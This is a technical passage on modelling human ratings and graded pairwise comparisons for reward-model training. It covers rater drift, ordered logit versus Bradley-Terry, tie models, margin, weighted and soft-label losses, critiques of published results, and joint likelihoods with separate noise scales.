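A rater's standards can also change over time. In the threshold model, the shift then depends on the time t:

b_jk(t) = b_k + d_j(t)

*Bayesian Joint Modeling of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability with Multilevel Data* (2024) describes an ordered probit model with an effect for each rater at each time. Partial pooling can link a rater's effects across times, so that last month's ratings help estimate how strict that rater is this month.

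A rater's use of the scale can drift over time, which is easy to overlook. Two annotators for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) judged whether a turn of phrase in research papers was annoying. One of them called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the examples came in random order, the jump affected all types of example about equally and did little harm to comparisons between them. If a developer had all the coding answers rated in March and all the poems in April, a similar jump would distort the comparison between coding answers and poems.

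If all raters become stricter together, the ratings change as they would if the answers had become worse. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) encountered this problem in fortnightly reviews of an AI agent. Differences between fortnights explained only 1.4% of the variance in scores, and adding differences between reviewers raised this to 16.2%. The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers, which reveals when one person's standards move relative to another's. This can't detect a drift that all reviewers share, so the paper has to assume that none occurred. Mixing old answers into new batches would test that assumption, since the quality of the old answers cannot have changed.

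The same precautions apply to AI raters. Sachdeva and Boudol found in *Rating the Raters* (2026) that nine language models differed systematically from people in severity and scale use when rating hate speech. A new version of an AI judge may have different cutpoints, so *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends treating each version as a separate rater.

Comparisons cancel out a change in a rater's strictness, because the rater judges both answers by the same standard, but they don't cancel out a change in what the rater values. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could change which answers annotators prefer, and could affect many annotators at once. They propose ways to test this but have no data yet.

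### What unusual raters lose

Partial pooling makes the estimates more accurate for raters as a group but less accurate for some unusual raters. For example, a rater with five ratings might have cutpoints 1.5 units higher than average, when the standard deviation across raters is 0.5. With a weight of 0.28 on the rater's own data, the pooled estimate of the shift is 0.42 on average. The model attributes the remaining 1.08 to the answers, so the rewards it learns for them are too low. The typical error in the estimated shift is 1.10 after pooling, compared with 0.80 using only this rater's data.

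If scale use follows a normal distribution, such raters are very rare. But a small community may share a way of scoring, and the assumption of one normal distribution then fails for its members. As Raj points out, the method also shrinks estimates toward the average most strongly for people with few ratings, who may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. Marquardt and Pemstein reduce this problem by pooling each expert first with others who rate the same country. In PRISM, pooling by standard demographic groups would not have helped much. Of six characteristics, including age, region and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable link to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variance.

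Pulling a minority's cutpoints towards the average misstates how its members use the scale. Fitting a single latent reward for everybody can do more harm, because it can't represent their different tastes. One expert in Marquardt and Pemstein's data rated Russia under Stalin as freer from political killings than at other times. Models that estimate each expert's reliability give such an expert less weight, which is reasonable when the question has a factual answer. When the question is whether a joke is funny or a political answer is fair, the same models treat a consistent minority view as a sign of unreliability. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when unusual views matter for a decision. The check should cover their comparisons as well as their scores, because correcting for scale use can make predicted scores more accurate without changing any predicted choice.

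## How do thresholds handle answers such as "slightly better"?

A graded comparison has labels, or grades, such as "slightly better" and "much better". The threshold model for ratings needs only one change to handle them, which is to replace the reward of a single item with the difference between two rewards:

d = r_A − r_B

As with ratings, if the noise is logistic and the cutpoints are c_k, the chance of grade k or lower is σ(c_k − d), where low grades favour B and high grades favour A. With a single cutpoint at zero, the chance that A wins is 1 − σ(−d) = σ(d), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore the ordered logit with two grades.

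A common scale has seven grades, separated by six cutpoints. The table gives the chance of each grade when the cutpoints are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.

| Grade | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B much better | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| B better | 13.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| B slightly better | 19.5% | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| About equal | 24.5% | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| A slightly better | 19.5% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
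| A better | 13.5% | 25.8% | 31.8% |
| A much better | 4.7% | 11.9% | 50.0% |

Suppose the current gap is d = 3 and a rater answers "A slightly better". Bradley-Terry training counts this as a win for A and widens the gap a little, with a loss gradient of −0.05. The ordered logit gradient is the chance of a higher grade minus the chance of a lower one, 0.82 − 0.08 = 0.74. Training therefore narrows the gap, because the answer is evidence that A is better but not much better.

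These cutpoints are symmetric around zero. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that they must be symmetric if people use each grade in the same way whichever answer they prefer. Symmetry leaves three numbers to learn instead of six. It also assumes that raters don't favour one position on the screen, since that would shift all the cutpoints in the same direction. Raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

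Like plain comparisons, graded answers do not measure absolute quality and are unaffected by a rater's strictness. However, they reintroduce differences in how readily raters use the extremes of a scale. Someone who avoids the extremes will rarely answer "much better", so the model needs wider cutpoints for that person.

### Two older models of ties

Statisticians worked out the case of three grades (win, tie and loss) in the 1960s. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the difference is too small to perceive. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) write the resulting chance that A wins as σ(d − c) and the chance that B wins as σ(−d − c), with the remaining probability going to a tie. This is an ordered logit with cutpoints at −c and c. If c is about 1.10, two equally good answers tie half the time.

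Davidson started in 1970 from a different requirement, that allowing ties should not change the odds of A beating B. His formula is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))

where a larger ν makes ties more common. The log-odds of a tie against a loss, and of a win against a tie, each rise by half a unit per unit of d. Davidson's model is therefore an adjacent-category logit, like rating-based reinforcement learning, whereas Rao and Kupper's is cumulative.

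The choice of tie model matters if a developer throws the ties away. If d = 1 and equal answers tie half the time in both models, Rao and Kupper's model gives 47.5% wins for A, 41.5% ties and 10.9% wins for B, while Davidson's gives 38.7%, 47.0% and 14.3%. Fitting Bradley-Terry to the wins alone recovers the correct gap of 1 if the data follow Davidson's model, but gives 1.47 if they follow Rao and Kupper's.

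Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They added pairs of nearly equal quality to translation and summarisation data. Performance fell when they labelled these pairs as wins and used ordinary DPO, but not when they labelled them as ties and used either tie model. They chose the ties using automatic scores, for example by pairing the two translations with the closest quality scores, so the experiment did not test how people use a tie option. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties and names human-labelled ties as future work.

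### Margins, weights and soft labels

Most developers who use grades have kept the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusted it by hand. In the formulas below, d is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

*Llama 2* (2023), the report on a family of Meta's language models, subtracts a margin m that grows with the grade:

L = −log σ(d − m)

One version of the margin loss used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". The margin loss keeps only one of the three terms in the ordered logit loss for a middle category, the penalty at the lower border, and uses the margin m as that border. It therefore assumes that the developer already knows the borders. Because it has no penalty at the upper border, a label of "slightly better" never counts as evidence against a large gap in reward.

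In Meta's tests, the margin made the reward model more accurate on clearly separated pairs. It also pushed rewards towards two extremes, and a larger margin strengthened both effects. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which calculates a strength for each preference, found only a minor gain from margins on strong preferences, where the gaps were already large. Combining margins with soft labels worked much better there.

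*HelpSteer2-Preference* instead weights the loss by the grade:

L = −m log σ(d)

With m equal to 1, 2 or 3, this is the same as showing the model a "much better" pair three times, which assumes that one strong preference should count as much as three slight ones. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers, a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 92.7, against 91.5 for both the plain and the margin loss. The researchers picked the reported checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, so the 1.2-point lead is weak evidence.

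The soft-label approach replaces certainty about the winner with a probability p:

L = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* credits this use of grades to a 2024 report on Apple's language models and gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of p. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, so each grade has a fixed target for the gap d, in this case 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. This is close to treating a rating as a number, because the developer decides in advance how large a gap each label represents.

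The losses can disagree about which answer is better. Suppose two people say that A is slightly better and a third says that B is much better. If training can set the gap between A and B freely, it settles at these values:

| Loss | Values for "slightly" and "much" | r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | None | 0.69 |
| Margin | Margins of 1 and 3 | 1.03 |
| Weighted | Weights of 1 and 3 | −0.41 |
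| Soft label | Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Ordered logit | Cutpoints of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 | −0.09 |

The margin loss favours A even more than plain Bradley-Terry does, despite the strong objection. When a gap is far on the wrong side of a margin, the gradient is almost constant, so giving the objector a larger margin has very little effect, while the other two raters' margins still widen the gap. Weighting reverses the majority preference. The ordered logit scores the pair as nearly equal. Its result also depends on the cutpoints, but it can learn those from the rest of the data.

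### Learned cutpoints against the shortcuts

*Beyond Binary Preferences*, by Afsharrad and colleagues, compares all these approaches except plain Bradley-Terry in its main experiments. They trained reward models from three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and the newer HelpSteer3, two datasets of human comparisons on the seven-grade scale. They then measured how often each reward model ranked the better answer first on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and to style. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Free" means that the ordered logit learned six separate cutpoints. The all-threshold loss also used free cutpoints.

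| Benchmark | Training data | Base model | Symmetric | Free | All-threshold | Margin | Weighted | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | Llama | 84.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer3 | Llama | 80.7 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 |
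| RewardBench | HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 76.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer2 | Llama | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 64.7 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 63.7 | 57.3 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 | Llama | 67.6 | 66.6 | 64.8 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
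| RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 61.5 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 |

The symmetric model has the best average in 7 of the 12 settings. The shortcuts win four, the all-threshold loss wins one and the free cutpoints win none. Over all 12, the symmetric model averages 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for weighting, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels. It beats weighting and margins in nine settings each, and soft labels in eleven. The gain looks real, but it is uneven, since the best shortcut wins in three of the four settings with Mistral.

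The results for free cutpoints give reason to doubt the precision of these figures. Free cutpoints can represent any symmetric solution and add only three numbers to a network with billions, yet they average 3.5 points less than symmetric cutpoints, which is hard to explain by ordinary overfitting. Afsharrad and colleagues take the gap as a sign that people's preferences really are symmetric, but unstable training or luck could also produce it. The researchers trained each method once per setting, always with the same random seed, and excluded checkpoints from periods when the cutpoints jumped from one stable arrangement to another.

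HelpSteer2 is also an imperfect test of a seven-grade model. Its raters had no option for "equal", so a pair gets the middle grade only when the average of conflicting labels rounds to zero. About 22% of pairs have this grade. *HelpSteer2-Preference* dropped them from training, but *Beyond Binary Preferences* kept them, as its pair count shows. An even split between raters suggests a gap near zero, but each pair has only a single averaged label in training, so the model cannot use the raters' disagreement to estimate their noise.

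### Predicting the grade itself

Both benchmarks check only the order of two answers. To see whether the model also learned the size of the gap, Afsharrad and colleagues froze each trained reward model and fitted cutpoints to its reward gaps. They then compared how well the model and the three shortcuts predicted the grades of 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs.

| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade | Within two grades | Average miss, in grades |
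|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric model, cutpoints learned jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |
| Soft label, cutpoints fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Margin, cutpoints fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Weighted, cutpoints fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |

Elsewhere, the paper reports about 55% exact matches and 85% within one grade on HelpSteer3 validation data, with Llama as the base model. On the HelpSteer2 pairs used for training, the symmetric model got 60.2% exactly right, about twice its rate on new pairs.

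Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that fitting cutpoints afterwards cannot replace joint training, but their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. All three shortcuts do worse than a constant guess, so something in the fitting procedure went wrong. If the test pairs have the same mix of grades as the whole dataset, always answering "equal" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one grade 55% of the time.

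One likely cause is that the procedure fitted only the cutpoints and kept the noise scale at 1. If a reward model's gaps are several times too large for that noise scale, moving the cutpoints cannot shrink them. The procedure also fitted the cutpoints on pairs the models had already trained on for five epochs (complete passes through the data), and *HelpSteer2-Preference* found that Bradley-Terry models overfit after one. A fairer test would fit both the cutpoints and the noise scale on new pairs. The joint model does beat the constant guess, so it learned something about the size of preferences.

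### Did errors become 87% smaller?

*Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports that the symmetric model makes fewer and much smaller ranking errors than plain Bradley-Terry. With Llama and HelpSteer2, it ordered 282 RewardBench pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for Bradley-Terry. In the pairs it got wrong, the worse answer's reward exceeded the better one's by 0.501 on average, compared with 3.827 for Bradley-Terry.

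The 87% fall in the average error margin depends on the units of reward, unlike the fall in the number of errors. Dividing every reward by ten would cut the average error margin by 90% without changing the order of any pair. The paper compares raw margins without putting the two models on a common scale, for example by dividing each model's margins by its typical reward gap between answers.

Both losses assume noise of scale 1, so their units would match if each model had estimated its scale well. But the penalty on the cutpoints also holds down the rewards in the symmetric model, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss has no such penalty. In the paper's plots, the symmetric model's rewards grow steadily without the penalty and stay within a few units of zero with it. The largest errors are about 20 for Bradley-Terry and 2.5 for the symmetric model, roughly five times the average error in both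 cases. This suggests that much of the gap between the models' errors comes from their different units.

The Bradley-Terry model may still be overconfident. Taken literally, a margin of 3.8 means 98% confidence in the wrong answer. But a developer could correct this without grades or cutpoints by dividing all the rewards by a constant chosen on held-out comparisons.

### Tests with corrupted labels

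Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted between 25% and 100% of the HelpSteer2 grades and retrained the symmetric Llama model. In their "systematic shift noise" test, they moved each corrupted label up or down one grade at random. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels, and was highest when every label was corrupted.

The test is milder than its name suggests. Random steps up or down create no consistent shift for the cutpoints to absorb. One step also cannot reverse a preference, because "A slightly better" can become "about equal" or "A better" but never "B slightly better". The benchmark measures only the order of answers, which this noise largely preserves. The scores are more useful as a hint of how much results vary between training runs. They differ by almost four points with no steady trend, and this spread is larger than the symmetric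 model's average lead over weighting or margins.

In a second test, the corrupted labels were uniformly random grades. RewardBench accuracy fell to 80.4% with 25% corruption, 75.7% with 50%, 72.2% with 75% and 53.2% with all labels random. On RM-Bench, 25% corruption made no difference. Neither test included another loss, so neither shows that threshold models withstand noise better than the shortcuts.

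### Grades as shares of a vote

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, a paper that later appeared at the 2025 ICML conference, give soft labels a probabilistic justification. Let the label Z be 1 if A is clearly better, 0 if B is, 0.5 for a tie, and something like 0.75 for "A slightly better". Their marginal unbiasedness condition requires the average label to equal the Bradley-Terry probability:

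E[Z] = σ(r_A − r_B)

Individual raters may be wrong as long as their labels are correct on average. When d = 1, for example, the labels must average 0.73, the share of people who would choose A if they had only two options. Training then uses the soft-label loss with the label Z in place of p.

Under this condition, the paper proves that graded labels lower the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that a model will do as well on new data as on its training data. The benefit comes from the labels being less random. Replacing a label of 0.75 with a yes-or-no answer that is "A" three times in four would keep the average but add noise. When d = 1, a yes-or-no label has a variance of 0.197, while a mixture of 0.75s and 0.5s with the same average has a variance of 0.004.

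In the experiments, finer grades produced better reward models, on data both similar to and different from the training data. Including some tied pairs also helped. But Liu and colleagues generated the labels using probabilities from a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and did so in a way meant to satisfy the unbiasedness condition. The results therefore show what grades can add if the condition holds, but not whether people's answers satisfy it.

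A threshold model generally violates the condition. With cutpoints at −c and c, the average label is

½[σ(d − c) + σ(d + c)]

With c = 1.10 and d = 1, this gives 0.68 instead of 0.73. Liu and colleagues' loss would then be lowest at a gap of 0.77, and a true gap of 3 would become 2.54. The answers would keep their order, but the gaps between them would shrink. Liu and colleagues give "slightly better" a fixed numerical value, so cautious raters who overuse it bias the rewards. A threshold model can handle shared caution by moving the cutpoints, but it has to assume a particular shape for the noise.

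### When grades add only noise

Grades can also make a ranking worse. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove that when a method ranks items by adding up their results, reducing the grades to plain wins and losses lowers the ranking error, given enough comparisons.

The result depends on how their model generates grades. The reward gap affects which item wins, but once the winner is known, the chance of "much better" is the same whatever the size of the gap. The size of the grade is then pure noise, so a method that adds up grades does better without it. In the seven-grade example, by contrast, the share of A's wins that are "much better" rises from 13% at d = 0 to 19% at d = 1 and 54% at d = 3.

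Which model fits better depends on the raters. In HelpSteer2, raters also scored each answer separately. The two scores differed by three or four points in 93% of strong preferences, and most often by one point in slight preferences. For those raters, at least, the strength of the preference depends on the gap between the answers.

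## How can ratings and Bradley-Terry comparisons train one reward model?

To learn from both the ratings and the comparisons in a dataset such as HelpSteer2, a developer can write down the chance of each judgement under one reward function r, then multiply all these chances together. The result is the joint likelihood:

L = Π σ((r_A − r_B)/c_p) × Π [σ((b_y − r)/c_o) − σ((b_{y−1} − r)/c_o)]

The left product covers the comparisons, with A as the preferred answer, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a noise scale c_p. The right product covers the ratings and uses the ordered logit with its own noise scale c_o. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used this form to learn how people want a powered exoskeleton to walk, and Tucker and colleagues built it into POLAR.

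Multiplying the probabilities of the ratings and comparisons assumes that the errors in these judgements are independent. If someone misreads answer A, gives it a 1 and then picks B over A, the formula counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence. Sending the rating and the comparison to different people avoids this.

### One training step

Training minimises −log L, the sum of the ordinary comparison and rating losses. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B has 0, the cutpoints are still −2, −0.5, 0.8 and 2.2, c_p is 1 and c_o is 2.5. In a training batch of two judgements, one person prefers B to A and another gives A a 5.

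The model gave B a 27% chance of winning, but B won. The comparison's gradient is 0.73 for r_A and −0.73 for r_B, which lowers A's reward and raises B's. The rating raises A's reward, because its gradient for r_A is the ordered logit gradient divided by the noise scale, (0 − 0.62)/2.5 = −0.25. The two gradients for r_A sum to 0.48, so this step lowers A's reward. The program then backpropagates 0.48 from A's score and −0.73 from B's, and both gradients change the same internal weights. Only ratings move the cutpoints, and this one slightly lowers the top cutpoint, b_4.

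If c_o had been 1, the rating's gradient would have been −0.77, and A's reward would have risen slightly. The noise scales therefore determine how much weight each kind of judgement gets when the two conflict.

### What comparisons leave open and ratings settle

Training on a comparison raises the preferred answer's reward and lowers the other's by the same amount, so comparisons within a prompt don't determine the constant that can be added to all of that prompt's rewards. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. Some developers set this constant by convention. *ToolRM* (2025), a paper on reward models for language models that call software tools, adds a penalty that centres the rewards on zero, but the penalty provides no evidence about whether the answers are good.

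Ratings supply that evidence through their shared cutpoints, but the developer needs comparisons to determine the ratings' noise scale. Even in the joint likelihood, doubling every reward, every cutpoint and both noise scales changes no probability, so one of these numbers must still be set by convention. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) shows the same for thumbs-up ratings combined with comparisons. If the developer sets c_p to 1, they can then measure c_o.

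For example, suppose A beats B 73% of the time. With c_p = 1, the gap between them is 1. Suppose also that A gets a rating of 4 or more 60% of the time and B 50% of the time. Under ordered logit, the log-odds of a 4 or more are (r − b_3)/c_o. They are 0.405 for A and 0 for B, so

(r_A − r_B)/c_o = 0.405, and c_o = 1/0.405 ≈ 2.5

A rating in this example has about two and a half times as much noise as a comparison. B gets a 4 or more exactly half the time, so its reward lies at the cutpoint b_3. If we set b_3 to zero, B has a reward of 0 and A has a reward of 1.

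Another prompt has answers C and D. C beats D 73% of the time, which fits rewards of 1 and 0 or of −9 and −10. If C gets a 4 or more only 20% of the time, its log-odds are −1.39, and its reward is −1.39 × 2.47 = −3.4. D's reward is one unit lower, at −4.4, although nobody has rated D. A developer can then check the model's predictions that D would get a 4 or more about 14% of the time and that A would beat C in 99% of direct comparisons.

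Evidence can also spread through chains of comparisons. In Goldberger and Rudi's example, people have judged item A better than B, B better than C and C better than D. A new rating of B then changes all four estimates. If there are only ratings and the items are independent, it changes only the estimate for B.

When image researchers compare only versions of the same picture, each picture's scores have their own free constant. In *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019) could not place one set of comparisons of people's ages in photographs on a single scale, because the photographs formed groups with no comparisons between them. They connected the groups by adding ratings.

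The absolute level of a reward model's scores matters when a system has to decide whether its best answer is good enough to send, or when a developer wants to find the prompts that get bad answers. The usual method of training a policy doesn't depend on this level. It rewards high scores and penalises moving away from the starting model, and adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change which policy is best.

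### Could one source of noise explain both?

The joint likelihood has two noise scales, but a simpler theory has only one. It assumes that a person perceives an answer's reward plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The person rates an answer by reporting the interval that contains its perceived value, and compares two answers by picking the one with the higher perceived value. Ye and Doermann, in *Active Sampling for Subjective Image Quality Assessment*, combine ratings and comparisons of images in this way, building on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's models of judgement.

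The rating part is then an ordered probit with noise s. A comparison involves two errors, and the difference between two independent normal errors has a standard deviation of √2 × s, so

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B)/(√2 s))

With normal noise, then, one source can produce both ratings and comparisons. We can test this, because the noise in comparisons should be √2, or about 1.41, times the noise in ratings. If c_p is 1, c_o should be about 0.71, so the 2.5 in the example is roughly 3.5 times too large.

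Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues estimated this ratio, c, on real data. It is the noise in ratings divided by the noise per item that the comparisons imply, so c would be 1 if ratings and comparisons shared a single source of noise.

| Task | c |
|---|---|
| Frequency of piano notes | 1.74 |
| Compressed high-dynamic-range video | 1.50 |
| Distorted images (TID2013) | 1.24 |
| Distances between cities | 0.91 |
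| Spelling mistakes in a text | 0.81 |
| Distorted images (LIVE) | 0.80 |
| People's ages from photographs | 0.76 |

The ratios fall on both sides of 1, even for two collections of distorted images. The paper gives no margins of error, and it warns that the values for piano notes, distances, spelling and ages also reflect how many judgements each task had. Its model has no cutpoints because it treats scores as continuous. Still, the spread is wide enough that assuming a single noise source would be risky.

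The ratio can vary for good reasons. Differences in strictness add noise to pooled ratings but cancel in comparisons, which raises c. Someone who sees two answers side by side may also make similar errors on both. For example, a reader in a bad mood may undervalue both answers, and the shared part of the error cancels in the comparison. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the comparison noise falls from √2 × s to √(2(1 − ρ)) × s. ρ would have to be about 0.92 to explain the 2.5 in the example.

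Logistic noise complicates matters further. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between two perceived values has logistic noise, which is how *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it. This does not mean that each value has logistic noise of its own, because the difference between two logistic errors is not logistic. The traditional choice for the single errors is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail on the right. If that error also produced the ratings, their formula would be

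P(rating ≤ k) = exp(−exp(−(b_k − r)/c_p))

Statisticians call this a log-log model, and it penalizes rating errors in one direction far more than in the other. With c_p = 1, if the excellent answer with a reward of 6 gets a stray 1, the loss is 8 under ordered logit but about 2,980 under the log-log model, because the Gumbel distribution makes large downward errors practically impossible. A stray 5 for a terrible answer with a reward of −6 has a loss of about 8 under both. Few developers would want to treat the two mistakes so differently. Reflecting the Gumbel distribution reverses the asymmetry and still gives Bradley-Terry, so we can't tell from the comparisons which way the errors are skewed.

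The mismatch between ordered logit and Bradley-Terry is small in practice. If every perceived value had logistic noise with scale c_o, the comparison probabilities would stay within about one percentage point of those of a Bradley-Terry model with c_p = √2 × c_o. The more important objection is that comparisons may not involve separate errors for each answer. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) distinguishes a person who perceives each option with random error from one who can't tell two similar options apart, and says that neither interpretation is correct in general. Someone choosing between two computers, for example, can read their specifications exactly and still be inconsistent. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many other ways to arrive at the Bradley-Terry formula.

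It seems best to treat ordered logit and Bradley-Terry as separate measurement models of one reward, each with its own noise scale. The developer then doesn't need a theory of how the two kinds of error arise. This approach assumes that people use the same reward for both tasks, which separate noise scales cannot guarantee.

### Estimating or fixing the noise scales

Forcing both noise scales to be 1 worsens the fit to both kinds of data. Suppose there are equal numbers of comparisons between A and B from the example, ratings of A, and ratings of B, and the model considers only whether a rating is at least 4. The ratings imply a gap of 0.405 and the comparisons a gap of 1. The best compromise is 0.78. It predicts that A wins 69% of the time instead of 73%. It also predicts that A gets a 4 or more 65% of the time instead of 60%, and B 45% instead of 50%. A free c_o would fit all three percentages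 exactly.

However, one pair of answers is far too little data to estimate c_o. With 100 ratings of each answer, the difference of 0.405 has a standard error of 0.29, so c_o could easily be 1.5 or 8. A developer would instead estimate one c_o from the thousands of pairs in the whole dataset.

Li and colleagues fixed c_p, c_o and the cutpoints in advance, because estimating them while a person walks in the exoskeleton can take too much computation. Tucker and colleagues set c_o above c_p because earlier studies had found numerical scores less reliable than comparisons. They also note that the right c_p depends on the range of the rewards, so a noise scale copied from another project is of little use.

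Goldberger and Rudi suggest calibrating their model from three quantities that are easier to judge: the chance that a comparison of two random items agrees with the true order, the chance that a rating is correct, and the share of items that get a thumbs-up. If the true rewards have a variance of 1 and comparisons are right 75% of the time, their formula implies a comparison noise of 1.41 in probit units. A developer can count the thumbs-ups but has to guess the other two quantities or measure them on items whose true order is known.

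With a neural network, learning c_o by gradient descent with everything else, as exp(a), lets the rewards grow without limit. Even with comparisons in the training data, a network that has memorised its training ratings can always lower the rating loss by shrinking c_o. It is safer to freeze the trained network and fit c_p, c_o and the cutpoints on judgements it has not seen, then divide all the rewards, the cutpoints and both noise scales by the new c_p to restore the unit.

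Each source of ratings needs its own parameters. When *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) merged several studies, it estimated a separate scale and noise level for each set of ratings, partly because some used 1 to 5 and others 0 to 100. In the joint likelihood, each rating form would have its own cutpoints and c_o, but all would share the same r. Personal cutpoints replace b_k with b_jk in the rating term and don't change the comparison term. If the developer leaves them out, differences between raters increase c_o. For example, shifts in strictness with a standard deviation of 1 would raise a c_o of 1 to about 1.14.

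### When one kind of data is far more plentiful

Developers often have many more comparisons than ratings. In an extreme case, Gushchin, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) collected about 1.8 million comparisons of compressed videos for *LEHA-CVQAD*, each between versions of the same source video. To put all 59 sources on one scale, they also had people rate a small selection: the best, median and worst version from each group, and the uncompressed original.

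Comparisons carry no information about the free constants, so the ratings alone determine how high a prompt's answers lie, however many comparisons there are. A few ratings determine this level only imprecisely. If comparisons have already fixed the gaps between a prompt's answers, n ratings of those answers estimate the level with a standard error of about 1.8/√n when c_o is 1 and 4.5/√n when c_o is 2.5. With twenty ratings, the standard errors are about 0.4 and 1.0. A network does somewhat better by learning from similar prompts, but because it shares weights between prompts, millions of comparisons can also shift the level indirectly.

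If comparisons outnumber ratings, they will mostly determine the estimated reward gaps between answers, as they should. The joint likelihood already weights each judgement correctly if the noise scales are right.

Some methods set the weight of each kind of data by hand. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) rank language models by fitting comparisons and scores from AI judges together. They raise the comparison likelihood to the power ω and the rating likelihood to the power 1 − ω, and report that the choice of ω matters. Their experiments use ω = 0.5, which gives both likelihoods the same power. Each judgement therefore has the same weight relative to the others as in the ordinary joint likelihood, and a source with ten times as many judgements still has far more influence. Halving both powers only makes the penalty on large parameters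 relatively stronger.

A weight also cannot replace a noise scale. The model of Katoch and colleagues includes the judge's severity in the rating term and a preference for one position in the comparison term, but ability enters both terms with the same unit. Under that restriction, changing ω in the example of A and B would move the estimated gap between 0.405 and 1, but no value of ω would fit both sets of percentages. Katoch and colleagues also give each prompt its own difficulty, which works because they rank models that answer many prompts. For a reward model, a free difficulty in the rating term would reintroduce the prompt constants.

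Batch sampling can also introduce weights by accident. Suppose a dataset has a million comparisons and 10,000 ratings, and each batch contains 64 of each. Each rating then appears 100 times as often as each comparison, which is equivalent to raising the rating likelihood to the power 100. Sampling ratings and comparisons in proportion to their numbers, or dividing the rating loss by 100, gives the intended likelihood.

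There are still sensible reasons to use a weight. Five hundred ratings that share one person's quirks contain less evidence than 500 independent ratings, and counting each for less is a crude correction. A developer may also trust one kind of judgement more for their purpose. In both cases, it is better to choose the weight by its effect on held-out judgements of both kinds than to start from a round number.

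### Turning ratings into comparisons

Many developers avoid a joint model by turning ratings into comparisons. If A gets a 5 and B gets a 3, they add "A beats B" to the comparison data and train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) describes this kind of conversion as a common way to combine the two types of data. The conversion loses information and can also add information that wasn't in the ratings.

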